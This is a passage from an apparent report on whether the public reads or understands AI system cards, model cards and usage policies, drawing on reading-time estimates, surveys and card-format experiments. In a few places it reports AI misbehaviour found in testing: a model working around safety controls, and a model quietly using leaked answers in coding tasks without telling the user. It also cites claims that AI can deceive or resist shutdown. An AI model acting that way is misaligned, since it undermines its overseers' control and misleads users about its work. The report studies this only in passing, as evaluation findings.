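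Neither score measures whether an ordinary person could understand the information, although a small part of the score in the 2023 and 2024 editions of the index depended on whether companies described risks in a way that laypeople could follow.

### Length and reading time

Anthropic's documents, for example, have grown quickly. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers by Workroom Productions, contrasts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in 2024 with more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the 2024 text, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, supplements the *Claude 3 Model Card*, a much fuller report on capabilities, safety, effects on society and catastrophic risks.

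The cards have still grown considerably since then, though not with every release. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic published in September 2025, has 148 pages according to *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a blog post about the card's section on model welfare. Anthropic's table of contents for the Mythos Preview card runs to page 245. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has 319 pages according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. The table of contents for its September successor, which covers version 5.1, ends at page 210.

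A rough reading time follows from the number of pages:

reading time = pages × words per page ÷ words per minute

At an assumed 350 words a page and 240 words a minute, the Sonnet 4.5 card contains 51,800 words and takes about 216 minutes, or a little over three and a half hours. The same assumptions give these times for the others:

| Document | Date | Pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum | June 2024 | 6 | 9 minutes |
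| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 148 | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 | 5 hours 57 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 210 | 5 hours 6 minutes |

Pages full of charts contain fewer words, so these times are too long. But 240 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and someone who has to look up terms like "sandbagging" will read more slowly. At half that speed, the Sonnet 4.5 card would take more than seven hours.

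Few people need to read a whole card. The executive summary of the version 5.1 card is four pages long and takes about six minutes to read at the assumed speed, but it is not written for beginners. For example, one passage covers how the "helpful-only variant" performed against a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic offers shorter summaries on its Transparency Hub, but the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 refers readers to the system card for capability test scores and to the usage policy for acceptable uses.

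Researchers have paid much less attention to readability than to completeness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closest to addressing readability, presenting the same test records in two ways. A research mode gives the technical details. The default summary mode, for regulators and non-technical readers, reports missing details in plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People who tried the cards in interviews liked them, and one praised the time they saved. These interviews are encouraging, but they don't establish that lay users would understand a model better after reading a card.

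### What a reader needs to know to use one result

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics, and reports a net score of 0.57 in the version 5.1 card. This was slightly below the score of the earlier Mythos 5, "although within error bars".

Many readers would take 0.57 to mean that the model got 57% of the questions right. In fact the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts a refusal to answer as zero:

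net score = (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Very different models can have the same net score. A model could reach 0.57 by answering every question and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, or by answering 57% of the questions, all correctly, and declining the rest. Users should check anything important the first model tells them, but could rely on every answer the second gave to questions like these. Readers have to turn to a separate chart of right answers, wrong answers and refusals to find out where Mythos 5.1 lies between these extremes.

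The reader also has to know that error bars show how far a score might vary by chance, so a small difference within them is weak evidence that either model is better. "Closed-book" means that the model answered from memory, although many people use chatbots that can search the web. The reader also has to remember that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1. Such names are easy to mix up. Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the previous card two days after publishing it.

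A plainer statement would give the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong and specify that it answered from memory. Users could then estimate how often to expect a mistake on similar questions without understanding net scores.

### Why test results differ from everyday chats

A reader who fully understands a test result may still not be able to apply it to their own chats with an AI. The developer chooses the test questions and usually the exact setup, while a person chatting at home asks whatever they like, may leave out important details, and uses a product that contains more than the model.

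One addition is the system prompt, the instructions that the company gives the model before the user types anything. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt made the model better at handling harmful requests. Results for the model without those instructions would lead users of the website to underestimate how well it handles such requests there.

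Safety filters may also switch a conversation with Fable 5.1 to another Claude model if it touches on certain biological or cybersecurity topics, in which case the user needs facts about both models. Anthropic tested the product with this feature on and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the replacement was less well aligned. The replacement was also less capable, so it could give less help to someone with bad intentions.

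Many safety tests also involve no ordinary users. For its behavioural audit, Anthropic had other AI models investigate Claude in about 4,100 exercises based on some 2,100 written scenarios. The scores reflect how often a behaviour occurred or how serious it was. Readers can use them to compare Claude models, but not to work out how likely Claude is to mislead someone about a recipe or a tax form.

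Anthropic does have some evidence from real use of the model by its own staff. It found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. This is closer to a frequency that readers could use, although the staff's tasks are unlikely to resemble those of the public.

Tests of what sounds like one quality can point in different directions as well. On honesty, a reader of the version 5.1 card will find all of these results:

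- In the behavioural audit, the model was somewhat more honest than earlier Claude models, and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task.
- On a test that pushes models to contradict what they believe, it was less honest than other recent Claude models. When instructed to, it was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked, for example.
- In coding tasks where the solution had leaked into the files, it used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

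These results are consistent, since a model can be truthful about its progress and still play along with a conspiracy theory on request. But the card contains no single answer to whether Claude is honest, and a reader's conclusion would depend on which test they stopped after.

Test scores can also be too high because some of the questions were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce answers it learned in training, and users with new questions would get worse results. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

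Developers could at least explain how they expect a test to relate to the real world. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of context in 20 reports on tests of advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report 0 for no information on a feature, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86 across all nine features, but 0.56 for the assumptions behind a test, including how its results relate to real outcomes. Eight reports had nothing on these assumptions. The scores measure how much the reports explained, so a low score doesn't mean the test was bad. The sample predates the very long system cards of 2026.

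### Rules and aims are not results

Usage policies are shorter than system cards and contain fewer technical terms, but a lay reader can easily mistake them for a description of what the model will do. Claude doesn't necessarily refuse everything Anthropic's policy forbids, such as writing malware, or help with everything the policy allows.

Anthropic's tests contradict both halves of this inference. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, and Fable 5.1 blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests because Anthropic set its filters to be cautious. Only tests or experience can show how a model will respond to a request.

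Readers may make a similar mistake with behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, by taking a description of how a model should behave as a description of how it does behave. Anthropic trains its models towards its own specification, Claude's constitution, but a model may not fully meet it, so Anthropic separately assessed how well Mythos Preview did in that model's card.

### Whether people read comparable texts

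What the documents contain matters only if people open them. The best observations of whether people read such texts come from software licences and terms of service, which are also long and written by companies about their own products.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) examined the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did stayed too briefly to read more than a small part.

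The researchers were testing an economic argument for long contracts. If enough customers read the terms and avoid companies with bad ones, companies have a reason to treat all customers fairly, including those who don't read them. One or two readers per 1,000 customers seemed far too few for this to work.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a new social network called NameDrop, which did not exist. The students had to agree to a privacy policy of about 8,000 words and terms of service of about 4,300 words. Reading both at a normal speed would have taken at least 44 minutes.

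About three-quarters of the students used a "quick join" button that let them skip the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read roughly 200 words. The researchers had hidden absurd conditions in the terms. NameDrop could share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and users would pay for the service by giving up their first-born child. About 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% gave no sign of noticing these clauses.

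The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. The students knew they were taking part in research and may have assumed that a university would not let them agree to anything harmful. The software shoppers were spending their own money and didn't know anyone would study their behaviour in this way, yet they read even less.

### How far this applies to AI documents

Usage policies are the closest match because they are part of what customers accept when they open an account. Someone who wants to start chatting has the same reason to click past them as the students had, so the share of people who read them is probably not much higher.

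System cards and behaviour specifications could attract more or fewer readers than terms of service and software licences do. Users don't have to accept a system card before using a chatbot, so a typical user may never see a link to one, whereas every NameDrop student saw the terms. People who do open a card have probably looked for it and are likely to spend more than 51 seconds reading it. Curiosity about AI may also attract some readers who would not open a software licence. Most users therefore probably don't read these documents, and those who do are likely to be a small, interested group that includes journalists and specialist bloggers.

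A small share of users can still be a large number of people. If one or two users in 1,000 opened a document about a product with 100 million users, the document would have 100,000 to 200,000 visitors. So a company could truthfully report heavy traffic to a document that almost none of its users had seen. These figures are only an illustration, and the software study is no basis for a forecast about AI.

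There is little direct evidence on whether the public reads these documents. AI companies don't appear to publish how many people open their system cards, how long they stay or which pages they reach, though a company could easily collect some of this for documents on its own website. Visit figures would be useful for measuring public readership only if they separated lay users from developers, researchers and automated programs.

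The closest thing to a field test concerns developers. Liang and colleagues chose 42 fairly popular Hugging Face models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took an average of 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to the other 92.

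The control group makes it less likely that a general rise in demand explains the result, but downloads are an indirect measure of reading. A longer card might, for example, bring a model more visitors through search engines even if few of them read past the first lines. People who download models from Hugging Face also tend to have technical skills, and they were choosing between models, which is the task model cards were mainly designed for.

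## Surveys of what the public knows about AI and its documentation

AI companies don't publish readership figures for their system cards, but researchers have asked users whether they know such documents exist. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (who work on AI rules or advise on them).

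### Awareness of model cards and system cards

About three in ten end-users knew of either type of document:

| Group | Know of system cards | Know of model cards |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | 29% | 32% |
| Builders | 73% | 76% |
| Policymakers | 68% | 70% |

These figures include both people who had used a model card and people who had only heard of one, so the share who have read one must be lower. Some people also say they know of things they have never come across, and the meaning of "model card" is easy to guess. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by including an invented document in the question.

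End-users who knew of system cards rated the cards' usefulness at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 among builders. The end-user score comes from only about 70 people, who were unusual among users in knowing of the cards. People can also find a document useful without understanding it correctly.

### Why public awareness is probably lower

Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid online studies, and another 110 through professional contacts. About 65% of the 400 participants were under 35, and 59% used generative AI every day.

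The general public uses AI much less. According to TechSpot, a 2026 Pew survey found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, and about one in four use them daily. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 16% of a nationally representative panel of US adults had used AI almost every day in the past month and 21% had not used it at all.

People who use AI more have also heard more about it. In the Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. People in a sample with many daily users will therefore probably know more about AI documents than the general public does.

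Smith and colleagues also required their end-users to use generative AI in their main role, which excluded everyone who doesn't use it. If 29% of US chatbot users knew of system cards and nobody else did, about 14% of all US adults would know of them (0.49 × 0.29). This estimate is likely too high, since ordinary chatbot users are probably less aware of such documents than people on Prolific. It is also rough, because only 36% of the participants lived in the United States.

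The recruitment may also exaggerate the difference between the groups. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through their own networks, and people who know an AI transparency researcher are more likely than their colleagues to have heard of a system card.

Many people haven't heard of the companies or products that the documents describe. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 US adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% of Claude. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, 74% were aware of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. Someone who has never heard of Claude or Anthropic is unlikely to look for a Claude system card.

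### What users want to know

Smith and colleagues asked about 13 features that could make an AI product more transparent. Six of them, such as source citations and confidence indicators, would appear while someone uses the product. The other seven, such as independent audits and public documentation, concern how companies build and oversee it. Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also said whether an AI tool they had used recently or regularly offered it. The researchers then calculated a gap for each feature:

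gap = importance − availability

Importance is the average rating converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Availability is the percentage of people who said "yes", their tool has the feature, among those who answered "yes" or "no". The gap is importance minus availability. For example, if a feature has an average rating of 4.2, which converts to 80, and its availability is 45%, the gap is 35.

The average gap was 35.6 for end-users, 23.0 for policymakers and 19.4 for builders, according to the note to the paper's chart, which also gives standard errors. The main text gives slightly different averages of 35, 22 and 17. In both sets, the gap is much larger for end-users than for builders, and the difference between policymakers and builders is small enough to be due to chance.

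The gaps are useful for comparing groups, but the numbers mean little on their own. An importance score of 80 and an availability of 80% measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much information is missing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The three groups gave almost the same importance ratings, so nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from how many features they thought they had.

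People may be wrong about what information their AI tools provide. 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said that their tool provided privacy information, although privacy policies are a standard part of such products. End-users had a gap of 38 for public documentation on how a system was built, what data it used, and what its limits and risks are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish such documents, so many people who answered "no" were probably using a product that had one. In these cases the document failed at exposure, the first step from publication to use.

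The calculation also leaves out the 97 of 400 participants across the three groups who weren't sure whether documentation was available. Counting them as "no" would make the gap larger.

The researchers described a chatbot that had answered a question about the location of the magnetic north pole, then asked people which three additions to the answer would be most useful. Across the whole sample, 74% chose an explanation of how the chatbot had reached the answer, 64% chose its sources and 48% chose a statement of its confidence. Among end-users, 72% chose sources.

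The end-users then considered a chatbot's answer about the causes of a four-hour headache. Sources and explanations were still the most popular choices, but the share who wanted a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. Only 6% chose a public document about the system, the same share as in the whole sample in the first scenario.

The 6% figure is not a fair measure of interest in what the documents contain, because the documentation option offered only a link. The popular options put information directly into the answer, such as the name of a source or a confidence of 96%. People with a headache may reasonably not want to open a long document. In the statement of limits, users were told to treat the system as a source of general information and to see a professional for a diagnosis, which is advice that belongs under "intended use" in a model card. Many users therefore want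 part of what a model card contains, but they want it next to the answer and when the stakes are high.

The largest gap for end-users was 55 points, for confidence indicators. An indicator would help them only if the stated confidence matched the model's accuracy. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 96%, users who believe the number will trust it too much.

### What people think a chatbot does

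A person can have an accurate picture of a chatbot without having heard of a system card, so other surveys ask about the picture itself. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and made the data public. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the answers. Nearly everyone knew the basic purpose of chatbots, with 86% choosing the answer that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer could say what happens when someone asks one a question:

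| What the chatbot does | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a human writes | 6% |

The survey counted next-word prediction as correct. Someone guessing at random among the four answers would choose it 25% of the time, so the share who knew it may be well below the 28% who chose it.

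Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. The survey's margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any subgroup, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. Still, if using chatbots taught people much about how they work, regular users should have been clearly ahead. They did do better on a question about training. Among all adults, 39% knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text, and 33% thought that programmers write down the rules.

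The survey also asked what "hallucination" means when people talk about AI, and 51% knew that it refers to made-up information. 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. The question tested knowledge of a word, so it doesn't establish the blog post's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. A user who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the term.

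The word "AI" means different things to different people. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. When people answer a general question such as "Do you trust AI?", one may therefore be thinking of ChatGPT and another of a science-fiction robot. Surveys that name a particular type of product, as Searchlight's did, give clearer evidence about how people picture it.

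Some popular beliefs also have no clear right answer. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey in which 49% of Americans who use language models said they think the models are smarter than themselves. A user might be right about this for algebra but wrong for judging whether a friend is upset. We can't tell whether this belief makes people trust a model too much without knowing which tasks they had in mind.

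### Is next-word prediction the right answer?

The Searchlight answer key describes how a language model generates text, but many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Someone who asks for a football result and sees the chatbot find a news page has some reason to think it looked something up. The database answer is still wrong in an important way, because the model writes new text and can misreport the page. The survey had no option that combined searching with prediction, so the 45% may include people who have noticed the search feature as well as people who think every answer comes from a store of checked facts.

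Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats the claim that a model is "just" a next-word predictor as a misconception. The model does predict the next word at each step, but readers can infer little from this about what the whole product can do. In one test that Lin cites, letting GPT-4 retrieve information raised its factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% without any change to the underlying model.

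Lin's other misconceptions also start from something true:

| Misconception | What is true | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI is just autocomplete | Models learn by predicting the next piece of text | Further training and tools such as search change what the product can do |
| AI gives the average of the internet | Models learn patterns from a huge body of text | Blandness depends largely on prompts and settings |
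| AI copies its training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most answers recombine patterns from many sources |
| AI remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chats don't change the model as they happen, but products can store them | Information may be in the model, the current conversation or a separate store |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the model itself |
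| AI thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Doing a task well is different from having beliefs and intentions |

Lin built this list from arguments and earlier research, so it doesn't show how common each belief is. It is useful here mainly as a warning about surveys and about texts that try to correct public beliefs. A leaflet that told people "it's just autocomplete" would raise scores on Searchlight's question, but might also lead readers to underrate a chatbot that can search the web and check its calculations with a program.

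A better survey question would ask people to predict behaviour, such as what a chatbot without web access will do when asked for the biography of a little-known local politician. People who think the chatbot looks up answers in a database would expect it to say it found nothing, while those who understand that models can invent plausible text would expect a risk of false details. The question tests functional knowledge, which users need when deciding whether to check an answer.

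According to the blog post, the database belief may lead people to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure whether people who held the belief checked fewer answers. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, participants who understood more about how a writing assistant worked did not catch more of its errors.

### How users judge answers

For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Interviewees shared their screens and talked through their chats. Many said that chatbots "think", "read" or "know" things. Some meant this only as a convenient way of speaking, but others meant it more literally and assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to.

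Most interviewees treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened them every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Others looked only at the names of the linked websites. This behaviour complicates the finding that users want sources more than almost anything else. Citations help people judge an answer if they open them, but links that only reassure people may raise trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

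Interviewees mainly checked an answer when it contradicted what they expected or when a mistake would have serious consequences. People who check only surprising answers will miss errors that fit their existing beliefs. Interviewees also disagreed on how to check. The most common method was to ask a second chatbot, which can reveal a mistake unless both chatbots make the same one.

A clear majority said that a chatbot had given them wrong information at some point, though few could describe a specific case. This suggests that people can know chatbots make mistakes without having a reliable way to recognise them. The interviewees kept using chatbots and were more forgiving of them than of news organisations, partly because they could ask a chatbot to correct itself. A few of the Americans said they wanted more documentation and training from developers on how chatbots work and how to get the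 best results.

CNTI chose interviewees for their variety, so these interviews can't show how common each habit is among users. People may also check more carefully when a researcher is watching their screen, so the interviews may overstate how often users open sources.

### What users want to know about privacy

Users seem to want information about privacy more than any other information about the company. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and only 6% expected a positive one. Heavy users were as pessimistic as people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

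Users also have beliefs about privacy that a document could correct. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who discussed their mental health with ChatGPT assumed that it complied with the US law protecting medical records. In other research, people thought that deleting a chat would remove whatever a model had already learned from it. Such beliefs can lead people to share information they would otherwise keep private.

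Cao and colleagues then interviewed 21 American users about how they choose and use AI tools. Fifteen said they had consulted official documents about privacy or security, 13 by skimming them and two by asking an AI tool to summarize them. That share is far higher than the one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers who opened a licence agreement, but the interviews relied on people's own accounts of their entire experience with AI tools, while the software study observed individual shopping visits. Someone who had glanced at a privacy policy once could truthfully say they had consulted it.

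Participants rarely chose a tool because of its official documents. Popularity influenced fourteen participants, ten of whom also took it as a sign that a tool was secure. One reasoned that if something went wrong with ChatGPT, everybody else would have the same problem. Popularity is easier to judge than a privacy policy, but a product can be popular even if its users don't know what it does with their data.

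When the researchers asked participants what information they wanted, nine mentioned who could access their data, and eight of those were worried about unknown outside companies. Five wanted to know what the company stored, used for training or worked out about them. Most test results in system cards describe what the model does, so they don't answer these questions about the company.

Distrust of the companies was another obstacle. Eight participants doubted the credibility of the available information, and three doubted that privacy settings did what they promised. After learning that some ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google results, one participant wondered whether Gemini's and Copilot's privacy policies were reliable. The Cumbrian sheep farmers similarly judged official advice by whether earlier promises had held up, but in this study one company's mistake also damaged trust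 in others. Four participants asked for independent evaluations of the companies.

This distrust extends well beyond a small group of interviewees. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of the adults in Pew's survey distrust companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% distrust the government to regulate it. Many people would therefore already distrust a company when they start reading its description of its own safety work, and government approval might not change that.

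A document can also reassure someone who has barely read it. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study felt somewhat better after opening a privacy policy, despite getting bored and not understanding all of it. A survey that measured only trust would count this as a success, although the participant had learned little about what happens to their data.

### AI literacy, trust and use

AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail. Researchers measure it by testing people or by asking them to rate their own knowledge, and the two methods can give opposite results.

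In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were usually more open to using AI. They drew on data from several countries and six further studies. The researchers think this is because AI seems more magical to people who understand it less, so that someone who doesn't know how a program can write a poem is more likely to feel awe when it does. People's views of how capable, ethical or dangerous AI is did not explain the link.

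If awe makes people want to use AI, an accurate explanation could reduce their interest in it. Whether this is good depends on the user and the task. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for legal citations may avoid a serious mistake, but giving up a reliable translation tool means losing a useful service. A person may also be eager to brainstorm with a chatbot and still be realistic about how often it gets facts wrong.

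Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a poll of 2,000 US adults that compares their tested knowledge with their views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for stronger AI regulation and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Its aims are a reason to look closely at the poll's questions and scoring, though they don't make the poll wrong.

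Participants judged whether AI could already do each of 16 things. About 24% of them got at least 12 right (high scorers) and 15% got seven or fewer (low scorers). High scorers saw more risk than low scorers did. For example, 79% of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But high scorers were also more likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts (91%, compared with 68% of low scorers).

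Among people who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of daily AI users and 39% of people who scored low on the test. On this question, the people who felt most knowledgeable were closer to the low scorers than to the high scorers. A document might therefore make readers feel better informed without improving their knowledge.

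The link between knowledge and worry may come partly from the test itself. Two of its correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and try to stop someone from shutting it down. Fewer than half of participants gave each of these answers. Someone who knows little about AI might choose both out of fear, while an equally uninformed enthusiast would choose neither. The scores would then partly measure attitudes, and worried people would appear better informed. Researchers could check this by recalculating the scores without the alarming items.

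Some participants also seem to have agreed with almost anything. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Given this contradiction and the subgroup's small size, its exact percentages should be treated with caution.

Using AI is only weakly related to either kind of literacy. Bryson Gillette found that high scorers used AI about as much as other adults did, although low scorers were more likely never to have used it. In the Searchlight data, regular users did little better than others on the question about how chatbots answer. Heavy users are more positive about AI, however. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 29% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used it in the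 past month. Using AI may make people view it more favourably, or people who already like it may use it more.

None of these surveys measured the calibration gap. To measure it, researchers would have to test the chatbot as well as the people, using the version participants use and their usual web search setting. This would take more work than a true-false quiz, but it would show whether more literate people are better at judging when to trust a chatbot.

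### Why surveys can't isolate the effect of a document

People who read system cards are probably more interested in AI to begin with, so a survey that compares them with non-readers may overstate how much the cards taught them. Suppose readers answered 70% of questions about a model correctly and non-readers answered 50% correctly. If the readers would have scored 68% before opening the card, reading it raised their score by only two points, not 20. Researchers can adjust for age, education and how much people use AI, but it is hard to measure everything that makes someone open a 200-page report.

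Low public knowledge doesn't prove that the documents failed, either. The share of Americans who thought that chatbots look up answers in a database was 45%, but it might have been 50% if companies had published nothing. Most people have probably never seen a system card, so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether reading one would help them. Information from the documents can also reach people indirectly. Someone who hears a journalist quote a hallucination rate from a system card has learned from the card, but would say in a survey that they had never read one. Comparing readers with non-readers would then underestimate the document's effect.

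Interviewing the same people again makes changes in opinion easier to see, but it doesn't show what caused them. The Annenberg survey interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again in the summer. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the full samples, and by a similar amount among the people interviewed twice. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The survey doesn't show whether news reports, electricity bills or conversations with neighbours changed people's minds about data centres.

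The same difficulty would arise if a company published a system card between two rounds of a survey. News coverage, a new version of the chatbot and people's own experience could also change their beliefs in the meantime. Researchers can separate the card's effect from these influences by choosing at random who receives it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before anyone reads the card, including in ways the researchers haven't thought to measure.

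## Experiments that gave lay readers a model card or label

Few researchers have given lay people a document about an AI system and measured the effect. Most of them used a card or label they had designed themselves, not one that an AI company had published. They have learned more about which formats people like than about whether readers understand the AI more accurately afterward.

### Early trials of model cards

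Mitchell and colleagues left open how different readers would interpret a model card. To study this question, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed ten experts in fields such as machine learning, language software and AI ethics, and then 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no formal training in them.

The participants thought aloud as they looked through documentation for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The documentation included a standard text card and an interactive version, designed by the researchers, in which readers could try the model on their own sentences and compare its results for different parts of the data.

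The experts expected a standard card to confuse people outside the field. One compared it to the summary of an academic paper. Another thought that good formatting and definitions would not be enough, and wanted the card to "help me understand why this matters". A third pointed out that people without training don't necessarily know which questions to ask about a model, so even a complete card may not help them much.

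Crisan and colleagues concluded that interactive features can help non-experts if the design guides them through the card. They hoped that trying out a model would encourage "productive skepticism", meaning doubt that leads people to check how far they should trust the model. But they collected reactions to the cards and did not measure how well anyone understood the model.

Hugging Face got a less favourable response when it asked people about several card formats. A few really liked an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, but most found it overwhelming. They described an ordinary text card as concise, complete and readable. An interviewer's presence may explain part of the difference, since one of Crisan's experts found the interactive features hard to discover.

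Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023) tested comprehension in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*. They gave non-experts either the real model card of an AI available at the time or a shorter version, and asked them questions about the AI. People with the full card could answer the questions, but they were less confident in their answers than people with shorter versions. They also rated the full card as harder to understand and interpret than a short one.

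Non-experts could find facts in a document written mainly for developers, which is encouraging for the learning claim. But they knew from the questions what to look for, and Crisan's expert thought untrained readers would need that kind of help. The lower confidence among readers of the full card is harder to interpret, because they either underrated themselves or were wrong more often than the others.

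A short version also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, so a company that wants to be trusted may have a reason to publish a long card, even though readers find it harder to understand. A long card could reassure people without informing them much, as a privacy policy did for one of Cao's interviewees.

### A one-page card and a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long impact assessments, keeping their content similar so that the comparison was fair. An impact assessment describes one use of AI, such as face recognition at a supermarket checkout, along with its benefits, its risks and the measures against those risks.

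The researchers first held three focus groups with 12 people, including developers, compliance experts and lay people. The groups wanted a card to cover the data a system collects, how well its models perform, who benefits, what could go wrong and where to report problems. One developer suggested printing the card on the box of an AI-powered speaker, and showing ChatGPT users a digital version just before they finish registering. Users would then see the card but might not read it, as most students in the NameDrop experiment skipped the privacy policy when they signed up.

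The finished card gives the system's name, purpose and legal risk category at the top, followed by the benefits, a table that lists each type of risk beside the measures against it, and details of the data and models. The researchers kept phrases to about ten words and avoided technical terms. Even so, an early version scored at a reading level for 16- and 17-year-olds, which is too difficult for many adults.

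Bogucka and colleagues recruited 235 people in the United States through Prolific: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 lay people who matched the country's population in age, sex and race. Everyone completed two tasks, one about the face-recognition checkout and one about cameras that read number plates in a supermarket car park. They used a card for one task and a full report, which covered the same subjects in more detail, for the other.

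Participants had to write an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Lay people wrote to the business using the system, to thank it or ask it to remove the system. The professionals wrote to an ethics committee. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing whether its writer had used the card or the report.

| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
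|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Lay people | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group wrote better emails with the card and spent less total time reading and writing. Lay people saved a little over a minute, and their average score rose by one point. With the card, they scored higher than compliance experts did with the report. This suggests that a document's format can matter as much as its reader's training, but the comparison is rough because the groups had different tasks and the raters knew which group had written each email.

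Most people also preferred the card, including 70% of lay people and 58% of each professional group. Lay people rated the card 63 out of 100 for ease of use and the report 49. One said reading the report "felt like I needed higher education" to understand parts of the technology. Others valued the report's detail, and 30% of lay people preferred the report.

Each person in the experiment used both formats, so differences between people can't explain the result. The raters agreed on 85% of their scores and discussed the rest with the team. But they had co-written the paper that introduced the card, and may sometimes have recognised its wording in the emails.

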